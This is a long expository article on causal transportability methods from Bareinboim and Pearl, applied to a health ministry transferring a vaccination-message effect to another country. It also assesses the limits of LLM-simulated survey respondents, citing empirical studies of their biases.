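Bareinboim and Pearl, the same two researchers with their names reversed, identify the smallest diagram that makes transfer impossible. It has only two measured variables. The message affects vaccination, an unmeasured cause affects both, and a square points at vaccination. The square sits directly on the outcome, so there is nothing to hold fixed in between, and the source trial can't stand in for one in the target country. The hidden cause rules out the other way round, which would be to compare recipients with non-recipients in the target country. In Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability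 of Experimental Results*, the proof consists of two sets of equations that agree on P, I and P\* but put P\*(y | do(x)) at one half and at 1. (The last line of the printed proof has the two values the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The ministry's position is slightly worse than this diagram suggests. Because the ministry has no recipients to observe, a square on vaccination is enough to block the transfer, whether or not there is a hidden cause.

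A square on a variable other than the outcome can also make transport impossible. An example is the letter that people may or may not open, with a square on opening. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no transport formula exists if one hidden factor influences both getting the letter and getting vaccinated, and another influences both opening it and getting vaccinated. This holds even though the mechanism behind vaccination is the same in both countries. The analyst therefore can't determine whether the effect can be transported by asking only whether people in the two countries make the final decision in the same way.

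A better trial in the source country would not help with any of these diagrams. Cinelli and Bareinboim use a diagram of this type to question the reputation of randomised trials as a gold standard, because even a perfect trial supports no certain conclusion about a second population until someone compares the two populations.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Between plain reweighting and outright impossibility lie many diagrams in which the effect is transportable in several steps. Pearl and Bareinboim give a recursive procedure for these, their Theorem 3. It declares P\*(y | do(x)) transportable if any one of the following holds:

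1. The effect is trivially transportable.
2. There is an S-admissible set Z, possibly affected by the treatment, and P\*(z | do(x)) is itself transportable.
3. There is a set W that accounts for the treatment's whole influence on the outcome, so that the treatment carries no further information about the outcome once W is known, and P\*(w | do(x)) is itself transportable.

Conditions 2 and 3 replace a question about the outcome with the same question about something closer to the treatment. The diagram is finite and has no loops, so the procedure eventually stops.

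Consider a chain in which the letter tells people where to get vaccinated (W), knowing this leads some of them to book an appointment (Z), and most people who book do get vaccinated (Y). The countries differ only in how readily people who know where to go make a booking, so the square points at Z. Assume too that no hidden cause links W with Z or Z with Y. By condition 2, booking is S-admissible, which leaves the letter's effect on booking in the target country still to find. By condition 3, the letter influences booking only through knowledge, which leaves its effect on knowledge. No square has any path to knowledge, so the analyst can copy that effect from the source trial. Put together:

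P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Σ_w P(w | do(x)) · P\*(z | w)

The source trial supplies the first two factors. The last is the share of people in the target country who book, taken separately for those who know where to go and those who don't. An ordinary survey can measure this even though nobody there has had a letter, because people also learn where clinics are in other ways. This makes the longer chain more useful to the ministry than the single step of opening the letter, if the diagram is right.

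A formula like this also shows which data to collect. In the most intricate example in Pearl and Bareinboim, the procedure shows that two of the seven variables never need measuring, and that the target country has to supply only P\*(t) and P\*(z | w). An analyst who derives the formula before commissioning a survey can omit many questions and won't discover afterwards that a necessary one is missing.

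### What "complete" means

Any formula the recursive procedure finds is correct, but the procedure sometimes fails to find one for an effect that is transportable. *Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a diagram where this happens. It also proves that an effect is transportable *if and only if* the three rules of the do-calculus can turn P(y | do(x), s) into an expression in which S appears only in terms without do. The theorem doesn't specify which rules to apply in which order, so it gives no method for finding that expression.

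Their algorithm, sID, cuts the diagram into blocks of variables that hidden causes tie together. For each block, it checks whether the source experiments supply the answer directly and whether the target country's observations identify it. In the diagram where the recursive procedure fails, the target effect splits into three blocks. Two come from experiments in the source country and one from observations in the target country, and multiplying them and summing gives the formula. If the algorithm reaches a block that neither the experiments nor the observations can supply, it stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible, called an s-hedge. The simplest case is the two-variable diagram with a hidden cause and a square on the outcome.

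Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that no formula exists whenever it fails. Completeness is the more surprising property, because failing to find a proof doesn't usually show that none exists. It means that an analyst whose diagram contains an s-hedge can stop looking for a better estimator or a larger sample.

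However, completeness is relative to the diagram and the available data. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that a failure is final unless the analyst strengthens the assumptions. Removing a square from the diagram or measuring a hidden cause can make transport possible where it had failed, but a wrong diagram can produce an invalid transport formula. The original theory also assumes that researchers can run any experiment in the source country. Bareinboim and Pearl later covered the case where only some experiments are possible, and in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* they proved a similar completeness result for combining several source populations.

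### What the formalism takes for granted

Both countries must share one causal diagram. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists the requirements of this standard setting: the same variables, the same arrows, the same meaning of the intervention, and a known list of the mechanisms that may differ between the countries. The same meaning of the intervention could be the hardest to secure. For example, a letter from a national health service may not be the same intervention as a translated copy from an unfamiliar ministry.

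Pearl and Bareinboim relax this somewhat by letting the analyst start from the target country's diagram and add squares to it. But the method may fail if an arrow points in opposite directions in the two countries. For example, trust may lead people to get vaccinated in one country, while in the other an uneventful vaccination leads people to trust.

The theory also assumes exact distributions, as if every sample were infinitely large and every answer accurate. Pearl and Bareinboim list measurement error, biased samples, small samples and doubts about the diagram itself among the complications they leave aside. These can matter as much as the choice of formula. If the 30% trust figure should have been 40%, the estimate rises from 5.0 to 6.0 points. If the question about trust means something different in translation, the effects of 12 and 2 points apply to groups that the target survey hasn't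 measured. Selection nodes represent real differences between populations, so a trial that recruited unrepresentative volunteers needs a separate correction.

The theory is stricter than it has to be in one respect, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the equations and so allows any variable to change the effect of the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis and say that an analyst willing to rule out some interactions, as additive models do, can justify further transfers.

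Suppose the target country charges for the vaccine and the source country doesn't. That puts a square on vaccination, and the ministry can no longer get the effect from the diagram alone. But if the charge lowers everyone's chance of vaccination by the same number of points with or without the message, it doesn't change the difference the message makes, and the estimate of 5.0 still holds.

Additivity is a strong assumption, though, and whether it holds depends on the scale. Suppose a message raises vaccination from 50% to 60% where the vaccine is free, and the charge in another country has lowered the starting rate to 10%. If effects add up in percentage points, the message raises that country's rate to 20%. If the message instead multiplies the odds of vaccination by the same factor everywhere, as a standard logistic regression without interactions assumes, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 1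 to 6, and the rate rises only to about 14%. The ministry can't determine from the source trial alone which of these to expect.

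## Listing what a survey-fitted model supplies and what it leaves out

The formula that the ministry used for age and for trust,

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

combines the result of an experiment, P(y | do(x), z), with a description of the target population, P\*(z). A survey-fitted model learns to describe people, so it may be able to estimate P\*(z), but it can supply the experimental result only under conditions that most surveys don't meet. The table adds the other things the ministry might need.

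| Quantity | Meaning for the ministry | Does a model fitted to the source survey supply it? | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(y ∣ x, z) | Vaccination rate among source-country people of type z who happened to see the message, or not to | Yes, if the survey asked about all three | The survey itself |
| P(y ∣ do(x), z) | Vaccination rate among the same people if the authority sends the message, or withholds it | Only if the survey randomised the message or z covers every confounder | The source trial |
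| P\*(z) | Make-up of the target population | Perhaps, as an estimate | A census or a survey in the target country |
| P\*(z ∣ do(x)) | Share of target-country recipients who would open the letter, for a z that comes after the message | No | A small pilot |
| P\*(y ∣ do(no message)) | Current vaccination rate in the target country | Perhaps, as an estimate | Health records |
| The choice of z and the missing squares | The assumption that people alike on z respond alike in both countries | No | Knowledge of the two countries |

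Pearl and Bareinboim describe causal analysis as an engine with three inputs: assumptions the investigator is prepared to defend on scientific grounds, a question about causes, and data. A survey-fitted model can replace only the data. Data can test some assumptions. A causal diagram often implies that two variables are unrelated among people who are alike on a third, and a survey may show that they are related. But several diagrams usually pass these tests, as in the language-skill example. The analyst should run the tests on the real survey rather than on simulated answers.

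### A perfect fit and the wrong effect

Suppose half of the source country's adults are health-minded. Before the trial, 80% of them saw the message, and so did 20% of everyone else. A person's probability of getting vaccinated is 0.2, plus 0.4 if the person is health-minded, plus 0.09 if the person saw the message. The survey asked about the message and about vaccination but not about health-mindedness. The vaccination rates in it are

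saw the message: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.09 = 0.61

did not see it: 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28

A perfectly fitted model whose only input is whether someone saw the message will therefore show a gap of 33 points, 61% against 28%. The true effect is 9 points. The other 24 points arise because health-minded people make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the formula multiplies that 60-point difference by 0.4.

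A ministry that relied on the gap would expect 330,000 extra vaccinations per million adults from a campaign that would produce 90,000 in the source country.

The survey narrows the range of possible effects a little. Half of all adults saw the message, and 61% of them got vaccinated. Nobody knows how many of the other half would have got vaccinated if they had seen it, so the vaccination rate under do(message) could be anywhere from 30.5%, if none would have, to 80.5%, if all would have. The same reasoning puts the rate under do(no message) between 14% and 64%, so the effect must lie between −33.5 and +66.5 points. The economist Charles Manski introduced worst-case bounds of this kind. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, they are always 100 points wide, half the width of the −100 to +100 range possible without data, and a better model of the same survey can't make them narrower.

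### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The hierarchy has three levels. Associations such as P(y | x) are on the first level and interventions such as P(y | do(x)) are on the second. On the third are counterfactuals, for example whether a particular person who got vaccinated would have done so without the message. Full knowledge of one level settles everything on the levels below it. The theorem is about the opposite direction. For almost every causal model M, there is another model M′ such that

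P_M(v) = P_M′(v), but P_M(y | do(x)) ≠ P_M′(y | do(x)) for some x and y

where v stands for all the observed variables together. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here: if someone picked a causal model at random from the continuous range of possible ones, the probability of picking an exception would be zero.

In the example, M is the country where health-mindedness matters and the message adds 9 points. M′ could be a country where health-mindedness makes no difference and the message raises everybody's chance of vaccination from 28% to 61%. The two countries produce identical surveys, so training a model on the survey can't favour one over the other.

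The theorem therefore refutes the argument that a good enough fit to observational answers must eventually yield correct effects. But it guarantees only that M and M′ give different effects for at least one intervention, which may not be the one the ministry cares about. It also covers only the case where nothing is assumed beyond the data. A causal diagram excludes some of the rival models, and if it excludes all those that give a different effect for the message, that effect is identified.

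The theorem also does not show that a language model's estimate must be wrong. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, including reports of trials, before anyone fits them to a survey. A sentence such as "the letter raised uptake by two points" expresses a second-level fact, and a model that has learned from many such sentences might give a good estimate for a new letter. But the evidence for that estimate would come from the earlier trials, not from the model's fit to the survey.

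### When changing the treatment changes the person

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied how changing a treatment in the prompt can confound a simulated experiment. They varied a product's price in the prompt and asked whether a simulated customer would buy it. The resulting demand curves were implausibly flat. Changing the price also changed what the model assumed about details the prompt left out, such as the prices of competing products, the product's past prices and even the temperature outside. A high price puts a customer off less if competing products are expensive too.

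In an ordinary experiment, the participants already exist when the researcher assigns them a price. A language model generates the customer and the shop from the whole prompt, including the price. So even if the researcher picks the price at random, the customers who face a high price may differ from those who face a low one.

The same thing would happen to the ministry. A model fitted to the survey above has learned that 61% of people who saw the message get vaccinated. Its answers describe a group that is 80% health-minded when the prompt mentions the message, and a group that is 20% health-minded when it doesn't.

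One remedy is to state the missing conditions, with the same values in both versions of the prompt. In a later version of the paper, which uses a real experiment as a benchmark, Gui and Toubia warn that stating a condition makes it artificially prominent in the simulated decision, a problem they call focalism. Few shoppers think about the temperature when they buy a drink, but a simulated shopper whose description includes it may give it a lot of weight. The researcher has to choose between leaving conditions unstated, which lets them vary with the treatment, and stating them, which makes the decision less realistic.

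Gui and Toubia found it more promising to tell the model about the experimental design, for example that the shop sets its prices at random, although researchers normally hide the design from human participants. They also argue that better training data or fine-tuning can't fully solve the problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. "The price is $3" may describe a price a customer came across or one an experimenter chose.

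The ministry could remove the ambiguity by stating in its prompts that the authority had drawn recipients by lottery. But if there was no lottery in the survey, the fine-tuning contained no examples of how people respond to one, so the answer would have to come from the model's earlier training.

### When survey data are enough

There are two situations in which a model fitted to a survey does learn P(y | do(x), z).

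**The survey contains an experiment.** Survey researchers often randomise part of a questionnaire. For example, a random half of respondents might read the health message before a question about whether they intend to get vaccinated. Because of this randomisation, P(y | x, z) and P(y | do(x), z) are the same, so a model that learns one has learned the other. The analyst must include in every training prompt whether the respondent read the message, or the model learns a blend of the two groups' answers.

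The outcome in such a survey is a stated intention, and reading a paragraph during an interview isn't the same as getting a letter at home. The model also has to fit much more closely than usual. If 50% of one group and 55% of the other intend to get vaccinated, the effect is 5 points, but a model that is 3 points off in each group, in opposite directions, will put it at 11 or −1. An error of 3 points would be excellent in most studies of descriptive fit. The analyst can also calculate the source effect without a model, by subtracting one percentage from the other in the experiment's raw data. A model could at most help with groups too small to analyse on their own.

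**The survey measured every confounder.** If health-mindedness is the only one and the survey asked about it, the analyst can compare like with like:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The gap is 9 points among health-minded people and 9 points among the rest, so the formula gives the correct effect of 9 points. The weights must be P(z), the shares in the whole population. Using the shares within each message group instead would bring back the 33-point gap. The analyst also has to include health-mindedness in the prompts, because even a model trained on the complete survey returns the 33-point gap if the prompt mentions only the message.

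Measuring a confounder badly is not much better than leaving it out. Suppose the survey question correctly classifies four out of five people as health-minded or not. Among people it classifies as health-minded, 94% of those who saw the message really are, against 50% of those who didn't. Adjusting for the answer then gives an effect of about 27 points, which removes only about a quarter of the error. Even if the question classified 95% of people correctly, the estimate would be about 15 points, well above the true 9. Attitude questions rarely come close to that accuracy.

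The analyst must also avoid adjusting for anything the message changed. Surveys usually record everything in one interview, so a respondent's trust in the health authority may already reflect having seen the authority's message. If the message works partly by raising trust, comparing people with equal trust removes that part of its effect.

Nobody in the target country has seen the message, so a survey there meets neither condition. If it met either one, the effect would be trivially transportable, and the ministry could estimate it from target-country data alone.

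### Describing a country the model was not fitted to

A survey-fitted model could more plausibly supply the remaining term, P\*(z), the make-up of the target population. The test is how well the model describes a country whose survey answers it has not seen.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, prompted two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, without fine-tuning them. The data came from Round 11 of the European Social Survey and covered 30 countries, 42 questions and 685 respondents per country. In each prompt, Wang described a real respondent with 20 facts, such as age, education, income and political orientation, and asked the model for that person's answer as a number. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones.

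The median correlation for Qwen, the better model, was 0.44. Almost all of this came from the name of the country. With only gender, age and birth year in the prompt, the correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone also gave 0.52. Further detail did not consistently improve the correlation, and information about education, work and income made the ranking slightly worse. Wang concludes that the name triggers a single expectation about the country, which facts about the respondent hardly change.

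Results varied greatly between questions. Correlations were highest, near 0.80, for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, which is encouraging for a ministry whose formula depends on trust in an authority. However, the model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, including two on gay rights. Ten of the 11 used scales on which a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. When Wang named the ends of the scale in words, most of the reversals disappeared. The model seems to have captured the differences between countries roughly correctly but reversed the scale, an error that no one would notice without real answers to compare with.

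The transport formula also requires actual shares, so a correct ranking is not enough. Averaged over the questions, Qwen's answers were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points (Finland) to 1.40 (Bulgaria). Wang compared the model with a very simple alternative, the average of the neighbouring countries' survey results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neighbours' average was off by 0.056 for the median question and the model by 0.180. The neighbours' average was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Adding national income to the regional averages lowered the error to 0.052.

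In the trust example, the effect is 12 points for people who trust the authority and 2 points for those who don't, so the average effect is 2 points plus 10 times the share who trust it. If trust were a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.18 would put that share off by 18 percentage points and the ministry's estimate of the effect off by 1.8 points. With a true share of 30%, the ministry would calculate an effect of 3.2 or 6.8 points instead of 5.0. The neighbours' average would be off by about 0.6 points. An error of 1.8 points is serious, but much smaller than the 24-point error from confounding.

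The two models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards, so larger ones may do better. Wang also wrote all prompts in English and tested only Europe, where most countries have well-surveyed neighbours.

#### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning helps with countries missing from the training data, as Cao and colleagues showed for eight African countries. Giving their model the wrong country's name made its results only slightly worse, which seems to contradict Wang's finding that performance depended almost entirely on the name. The findings probably differ because the studies measured different things. Cao and colleagues scored how close the simulated answers were to the real distribution, and a model can achieve most of that closeness by learning how people in any country tend to answer a question. Wang scored the order of the countries, which a model can't predict from knowledge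 that applies equally to all of them.

Huang and colleagues reused Cao and colleagues' World Values Survey data in 2025 to test a second stage of training. After ordinary fine-tuning, their model learns how answers shift when one fact about a person changes, say from rural to urban, pooling that shift over many pairs of groups. For populations absent from training, the Wasserstein distance between a Llama model's answers and the real ones was 0.116 before fine-tuning, 0.073 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.064 after the second stage. For a larger Qwen model, the distances were 0.105, 0.067 and 0.062.

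These are real gains, but the comparison for new populations doesn't include a simple average of the countries in the training data, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models would beat Wang's neighbours. The second stage also assumes that moving from the countryside to a town shifts everyone's answers in the same way. If town life lowers trust among the young and raises it among the old, the method will tend to average out these opposite effects.

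#### A well-documented country

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center tested simulated surveys made of "digital twins" in the United States. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. The United States is heavily represented in models' training text, so this result suggests that having a lot of text about a country is not enough for a model to estimate opinion there well. Because the test covered only one country, it can't show how well a model transfers to another.

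Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, studied attitudes close to the ministry's problem. They gave three newer models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) six facts about each of 340 respondents to a 2022 American survey and asked each model to predict two answers about vaccines. Of these respondents, 43% had a great deal of confidence in the government's oversight of Covid-19 vaccine safety. With the basic prompt, the models predicted 5%, 14% and 28%, respectively.

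If the ministry counted "a great deal of confidence" as trust, the real share would give an effect of 6.3 points. The models' shares would give 2.5, 3.4 and 4.8 points, all of which would make the campaign look less worthwhile than it is.

Only 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would, and GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would. Huang and Lee also tested an ordinary statistical model that used the same six facts, on respondents held out from its fitting. It came closer to the real distribution than any of the three language models on both questions, but it had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers, which the language models did not see.

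### Averages and combinations

Often z is a combination of characteristics. If the message works mainly on older, trusting people, the ministry has to know how many people are both, which it can't work out from the share who are older and the share who are trusting.

Suppose half of the target country's adults are older and half trust the authority. The message adds 20 points among people who are both and 2 points among everyone else. The average effect then depends on how far the two groups overlap:

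- If age and trust are unrelated, a quarter of adults are both, and the effect is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 points.
- If exactly the older half trusts the authority, the effect is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 points.
- If exactly the younger half does, nobody is both, and the effect is 2 points.

A model could get the shares of older people and of trusting people exactly right, and the ministry still wouldn't know where the effect falls between 2 and 11 points, because that depends on how many people are both. The overlap wouldn't matter if being older and being trusting each added a fixed number of points to the effect regardless of the other, but the ministry would have to learn that from the trial.

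Wang's study shows how badly a simulated population can reproduce combinations of traits. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated answers and those of the real respondents they were based on was at most 0.028. A regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so those facts contained information that the models did not use. In a repeated run, 95% of the variation between Qwen's simulated people in the same country was random noise. In a population like that, trust is almost unrelated to age, and the ministry would calculate about 6.5 points even in a country where the correct answer is 11.

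*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports the opposite error in the Pew test, where simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found both errors when comparing three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, the models shrank or inflated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Overall, their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

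In Ratto's results, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On certain questions, they also erased real differences in access to services. Both errors matter for a vaccination campaign, where ease of reaching a clinic is a likely reason for a message to work in one group and not in another.

A model may also give the same opinion for everybody. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had models write arguments to suit people with different characteristics, using 100 respondents and 16 questions from the World Values Survey. On half of the questions, the arguments supported the same side whatever the person's sex, education or religion. For example, they always favoured letting the government use video surveillance in public places.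 The test was small and its models are now old, but the more recent American results point to the same weakness.

Even for one characteristic, a correct average may hide the wrong distribution. Suppose a message only works on people who rate their trust at 7 or more out of 10. An average of 5 could mean that everyone answers 5, in which case the message has no effect, or that half answer 2 and half answer 8, in which case it works on half the population. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of mismatch in a test using an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which people said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions. Several models came fairly close to the average number of packs. But the best model's distributions were a Wasserstein distance of 1.467 from the human ones, farther than the 0.641 obtained by using the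 overall human distribution for every promotion. The models did much better at predicting which brand people would choose, so the weakness doesn't affect every kind of answer.

Improving a model's fit to individual respondents doesn't reliably improve its fit to the overall distribution, or vice versa. Huang and Lee rewrote their prompts as formal survey records and varied where the respondent's party appeared. Averaged over those positions, the formal style raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents on confidence in government oversight but made its overall distribution less accurate. An analyst who chose a prompt for its accuracy on individuals could therefore get a worse estimate of P\*(z).

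### Using a real survey for the target population

Where a survey of the target country exists, it should supply P\*(z). A random sample of 1,000 adults would estimate a trust share of 30% to within about 3 points, which changes the estimated effect by only 0.3 points. The survey also shows how many people are both older and trusting, because the same person answers both questions. With a model, the analyst can't calculate a margin of error from the number of simulated people, because simulating more people doesn't reduce the model's bias.

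The survey has to measure the same z as the source trial, and a general question about trust in government may not identify the people who trust the health authority. Adding one well-chosen question to an already planned survey could help the ministry more than a much better model would.

If there is no such survey, results from neighbouring countries are the natural starting point, at least in Europe. Where those are missing too, Wang sees a use for models, but only for exploratory rankings on topics where researchers have already checked the model against real answers. A model could also help when one survey records age and another records trust, but none records both. It would then have to supply the relation between the two, which is the part it is most likely to get wrong.

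The ministry can at least check how much its decision depends on the guess. If a model estimates that 30% of people trust the authority, and the ministry thinks the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 45%, the formula gives an effect between 3.5 and 6.5 points. If the campaign would pay for itself at 3 points, the uncertainty about P\*(z) doesn't affect the decision. The money for a new survey would then be better spent on checking whether the effects of 12 and 2 points hold in the target country.

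## Judging whether similar people would respond alike in both countries

A descriptive survey can't show whether similar people would respond alike in both countries, however large the survey is and however well a model fits it. In the trust example, suppose that 40% of people in every group get vaccinated without the message, in both countries. In the source trial, 70% of adults say they trust the health authority. The message raises vaccination to 52% among them and to 42% among everyone else. In the target country, only 30% say they trust the health authority.

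Perhaps trust really is lower there. Then the message would add 5.0 points, as the ministry calculated.

Alternatively, 70% of adults in the target country may trust the authority too, but only three in seven of them say so because speaking well of officials is unfashionable. The survey figure would again be 0.7 × 3/7 = 30%. If people respond to the message according to their actual trust rather than the trust they report, the message would add 9.0 points, as in the source country.

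| | Low trust | Silent trust |
|---|---|---|
| Say they trust the authority, target country | 30% | 30% |
| Vaccinated without the message, those who say they trust | 40% | 40% |
| Vaccinated without the message, everyone else | 40% | 40% |
| Effects in the source trial, by answer | 12 and 2 points | 12 and 2 points |
| Really trust the authority, target country | 30% | 70% |
| Effect of the message, target country | 5.0 points | 9.0 points |

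The two accounts differ by 40,000 vaccinations per million adults, but the ministry can observe only the first four rows, which are the same under both. A language model that fitted both countries' surveys perfectly would reproduce those rows and be equally right under either account. The effect is therefore not identified, by Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, unless the analyst adds an assumption that rules out one of the accounts.

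In the silent-trust account, the square in the selection diagram points at the survey answer instead of at trust. The answer fails the S-admissibility test for the same reason language skill did, and people who give the same answer no longer respond alike in the two countries. In the source country, the message adds 2 points among people who say they don't trust the authority. In the target country, it would add 7.7 points among people who say this, because four in seven of them do trust the authority.

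In real data, the two accounts will sometimes imply different vaccination rates. Suppose that, without the message, 50% of people who trust the authority get vaccinated and 20% of people who don't. Among people in the target country who say they don't trust it, the vaccination rate would then be 20% if they mean it, but 37% under silent trust. Comparing the vaccination rates of similar people in the two countries before anyone in the target country gets the message can therefore be useful. A mismatch is a warning that they may not respond alike, though it could have other causes, such as clinics that are easier to reach. A match is only weak evidence that they would, since the rates in the table match exactly under both accounts.

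### Testing whether a question means the same thing

The two accounts disagree about what the trust question measures. Psychometricians, who study measurement by questionnaire, call a question comparable across groups if it has measurement invariance. A common model for several questions about the same attitude is

answerⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼ · trust + errorⱼ

where λⱼ is how strongly the answer to question j depends on trust, and νⱼ is how favourably people answer it at a given level of trust. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in both countries. Metric invariance adds that the λ's are equal, and scalar invariance that the ν's are equal too. Comparing averages between countries requires all three, because a country with a lower ν will appear less trusting than it is. Silent trust is a lower ν.

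The test needs several questions, because a lower average on just one could come from either less trust or a lower ν. With several, the analyst can look for a question whose answers don't fit the pattern of the others. If far fewer people in the target country say they trust the authority, but just as many say they would follow its advice in an outbreak, the word "trust" probably has an additional meaning there.

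But passing an invariance test rules out only uneven distortions. If people hold back equally on every question, and all the questions depend equally on trust, the answers look exactly as they would if trust were lower. The survey still passes the test, and the ministry still can't choose between 5.0 and 9.0.

A list experiment tests for reticence more directly. The survey shows a random half of respondents four harmless statements and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "I trust the health authority". No one has to say whether they trust the authority, and the difference between the two average counts estimates the share who do. That difference would be 0.3 if trust is low, and 0.7 if people trust the authority but don't say so. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of about one in the counts, the margin of error is about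 0.09, which is large for an opinion poll but small enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7.

These tests need human answers from both countries, and simulated answers are a poor substitute. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, examined whether simulated respondents reproduce the structure these tests rely on. They had 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had each model fill in the whole questionnaire in Lithuanian.

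An overall score from 0 to 1 combined the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, the reliability of one scale, one indirect effect and the differences between demographic groups. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to the other 163 employees. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

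Changing a persona's job role shifted the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the human difference of 0.46. But on the work engagement scale, 10 of the 37 models matched the human grouping of questions no better than shuffled questions might have, so it is unclear whether their answers measure engagement at all. The simulated respondents also showed four out of seven indirect effects for which the human data gave no evidence. This is a reason to doubt that a model can show how an intervention works.

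Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also ran identical profiles in Lithuanian and English. The answers differed by an average of 0.26 scale points per question and correlated at 0.889. This shows only that the models respond similarly to both versions, which is not evidence that the translation works. Lithuanians and English speakers might still understand the questions differently, so a model could easily pass an invariance test that people would fail. The researchers had no English-speaking employees to check this with.

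### What experiments at several sites show

When researchers have run the same experiment in many places, they can check directly whether the effects agree after adjusting for who took part. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) did this in *Beyond reweighting* with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The studies come from two projects in which laboratories repeated psychology experiments, following the same procedure as closely as they could.

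For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues used the full results from one site, but only the participants' characteristics from the other, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They adjusted the known result for those characteristics and calculated a range that should contain the other site's result 95% of the time. The ranges contained it less often than 95% of the time. Sometimes they did worse than ranges that ignored all differences between the sites, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjusting also didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to the other site's result.

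Their way of splitting up the difference between two sites shows how an adjustment can backfire:

target effect − source effect = (change due to a different mix of people) + (change due to similar people responding differently)

For the ministry, with people grouped by their survey answer, this gives

low trust: 5.0 − 9.0 = −4.0 + 0

silent trust: 9.0 − 9.0 = −4.0 + 4.0

Reweighting accounts only for the mix of people. Under silent trust, the two changes cancel, so an analyst who corrects for only one of them moves the estimate from the correct 9.0 to 5.0. In real data, the mix of people often explains little. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which it accounted for less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

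More encouragingly, they also report that, on standardised measures, the change in how similar people responded was usually smaller than the change in who took part. An analyst can measure the change in who took part, and so get some idea of how large the change in responses might be. They attribute the pattern to the many small, accidental differences between laboratories trying to do the same thing. They don't expect it to hold everywhere, and the difference between a country that charges for vaccines and one that doesn't is neither small nor accidental.

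#### A natural experiment in 61 countries

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2019), in *From Local to Global*, compared much more varied places, using 142 census samples from 61 countries that covered nearly 12 million women. The "treatment" was having first two children of the same sex, which is close to random in most countries and makes some parents want a third. On average, it raised the share of women with more than two children by about 4 percentage points, but the effect varied between samples far more than chance would explain.

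The researchers used each sample to predict the effect in each of the others, adjusting only for individual characteristics such as the woman's age and education. Between similar countries, the error averaged about zero. For most of the country differences they examined, including national income and women's employment, a gap of one standard deviation added 5 to 10 points of error, which is one to two times the size of the effect. Geographical distance was not clearly related to the error for this outcome, so neighbouring countries may be less useful for predicting effects than Wang found them to be for predicting average survey answers.

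Country-level information, such as income per head, women's employment, legal tradition and location, reduced the error much more than individual characteristics did. For a second outcome, whether the mother worked, individual characteristics hardly helped. How the effect varied with a woman's age also depended on where she lived, so results for women in a rich country can't be assumed to hold for women of the same age in a poor one. Dehejia and colleagues point out that the censuses recorded few individual characteristics and that some of the country-level measures are closely related to the outcomes, both of which favour the country-level variables in this comparison. Still, these results count against a plan that relies only on describing individual citizens to a model in ever more detail.

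Predictions from the best-matching earlier sample improved as more samples became available. At first, they ranged from 5 points too low to 8 points too high. From 1985, by which time there were 54 samples, they ranged from 3 points too low to 2 points too high. Even then, the error could exceed half the average effect, and few interventions have been tried in close to 54 places.

#### Too few countries

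A country-level characteristic has the same value for everyone in the country, so a trial in one country, however large, can't show how the effect depends on it. Trials in several countries may not be enough either. Suppose the effect was 8 points in a country where vaccines are free and there had been no earlier campaign, and 2 points in a country where people pay for vaccines and had already been through a long campaign. In the target country, people pay for vaccines but there has been no campaign. The effect there is 2 points if the charge explains the whole difference between the trials, and 8 points if the earlier campaign does.

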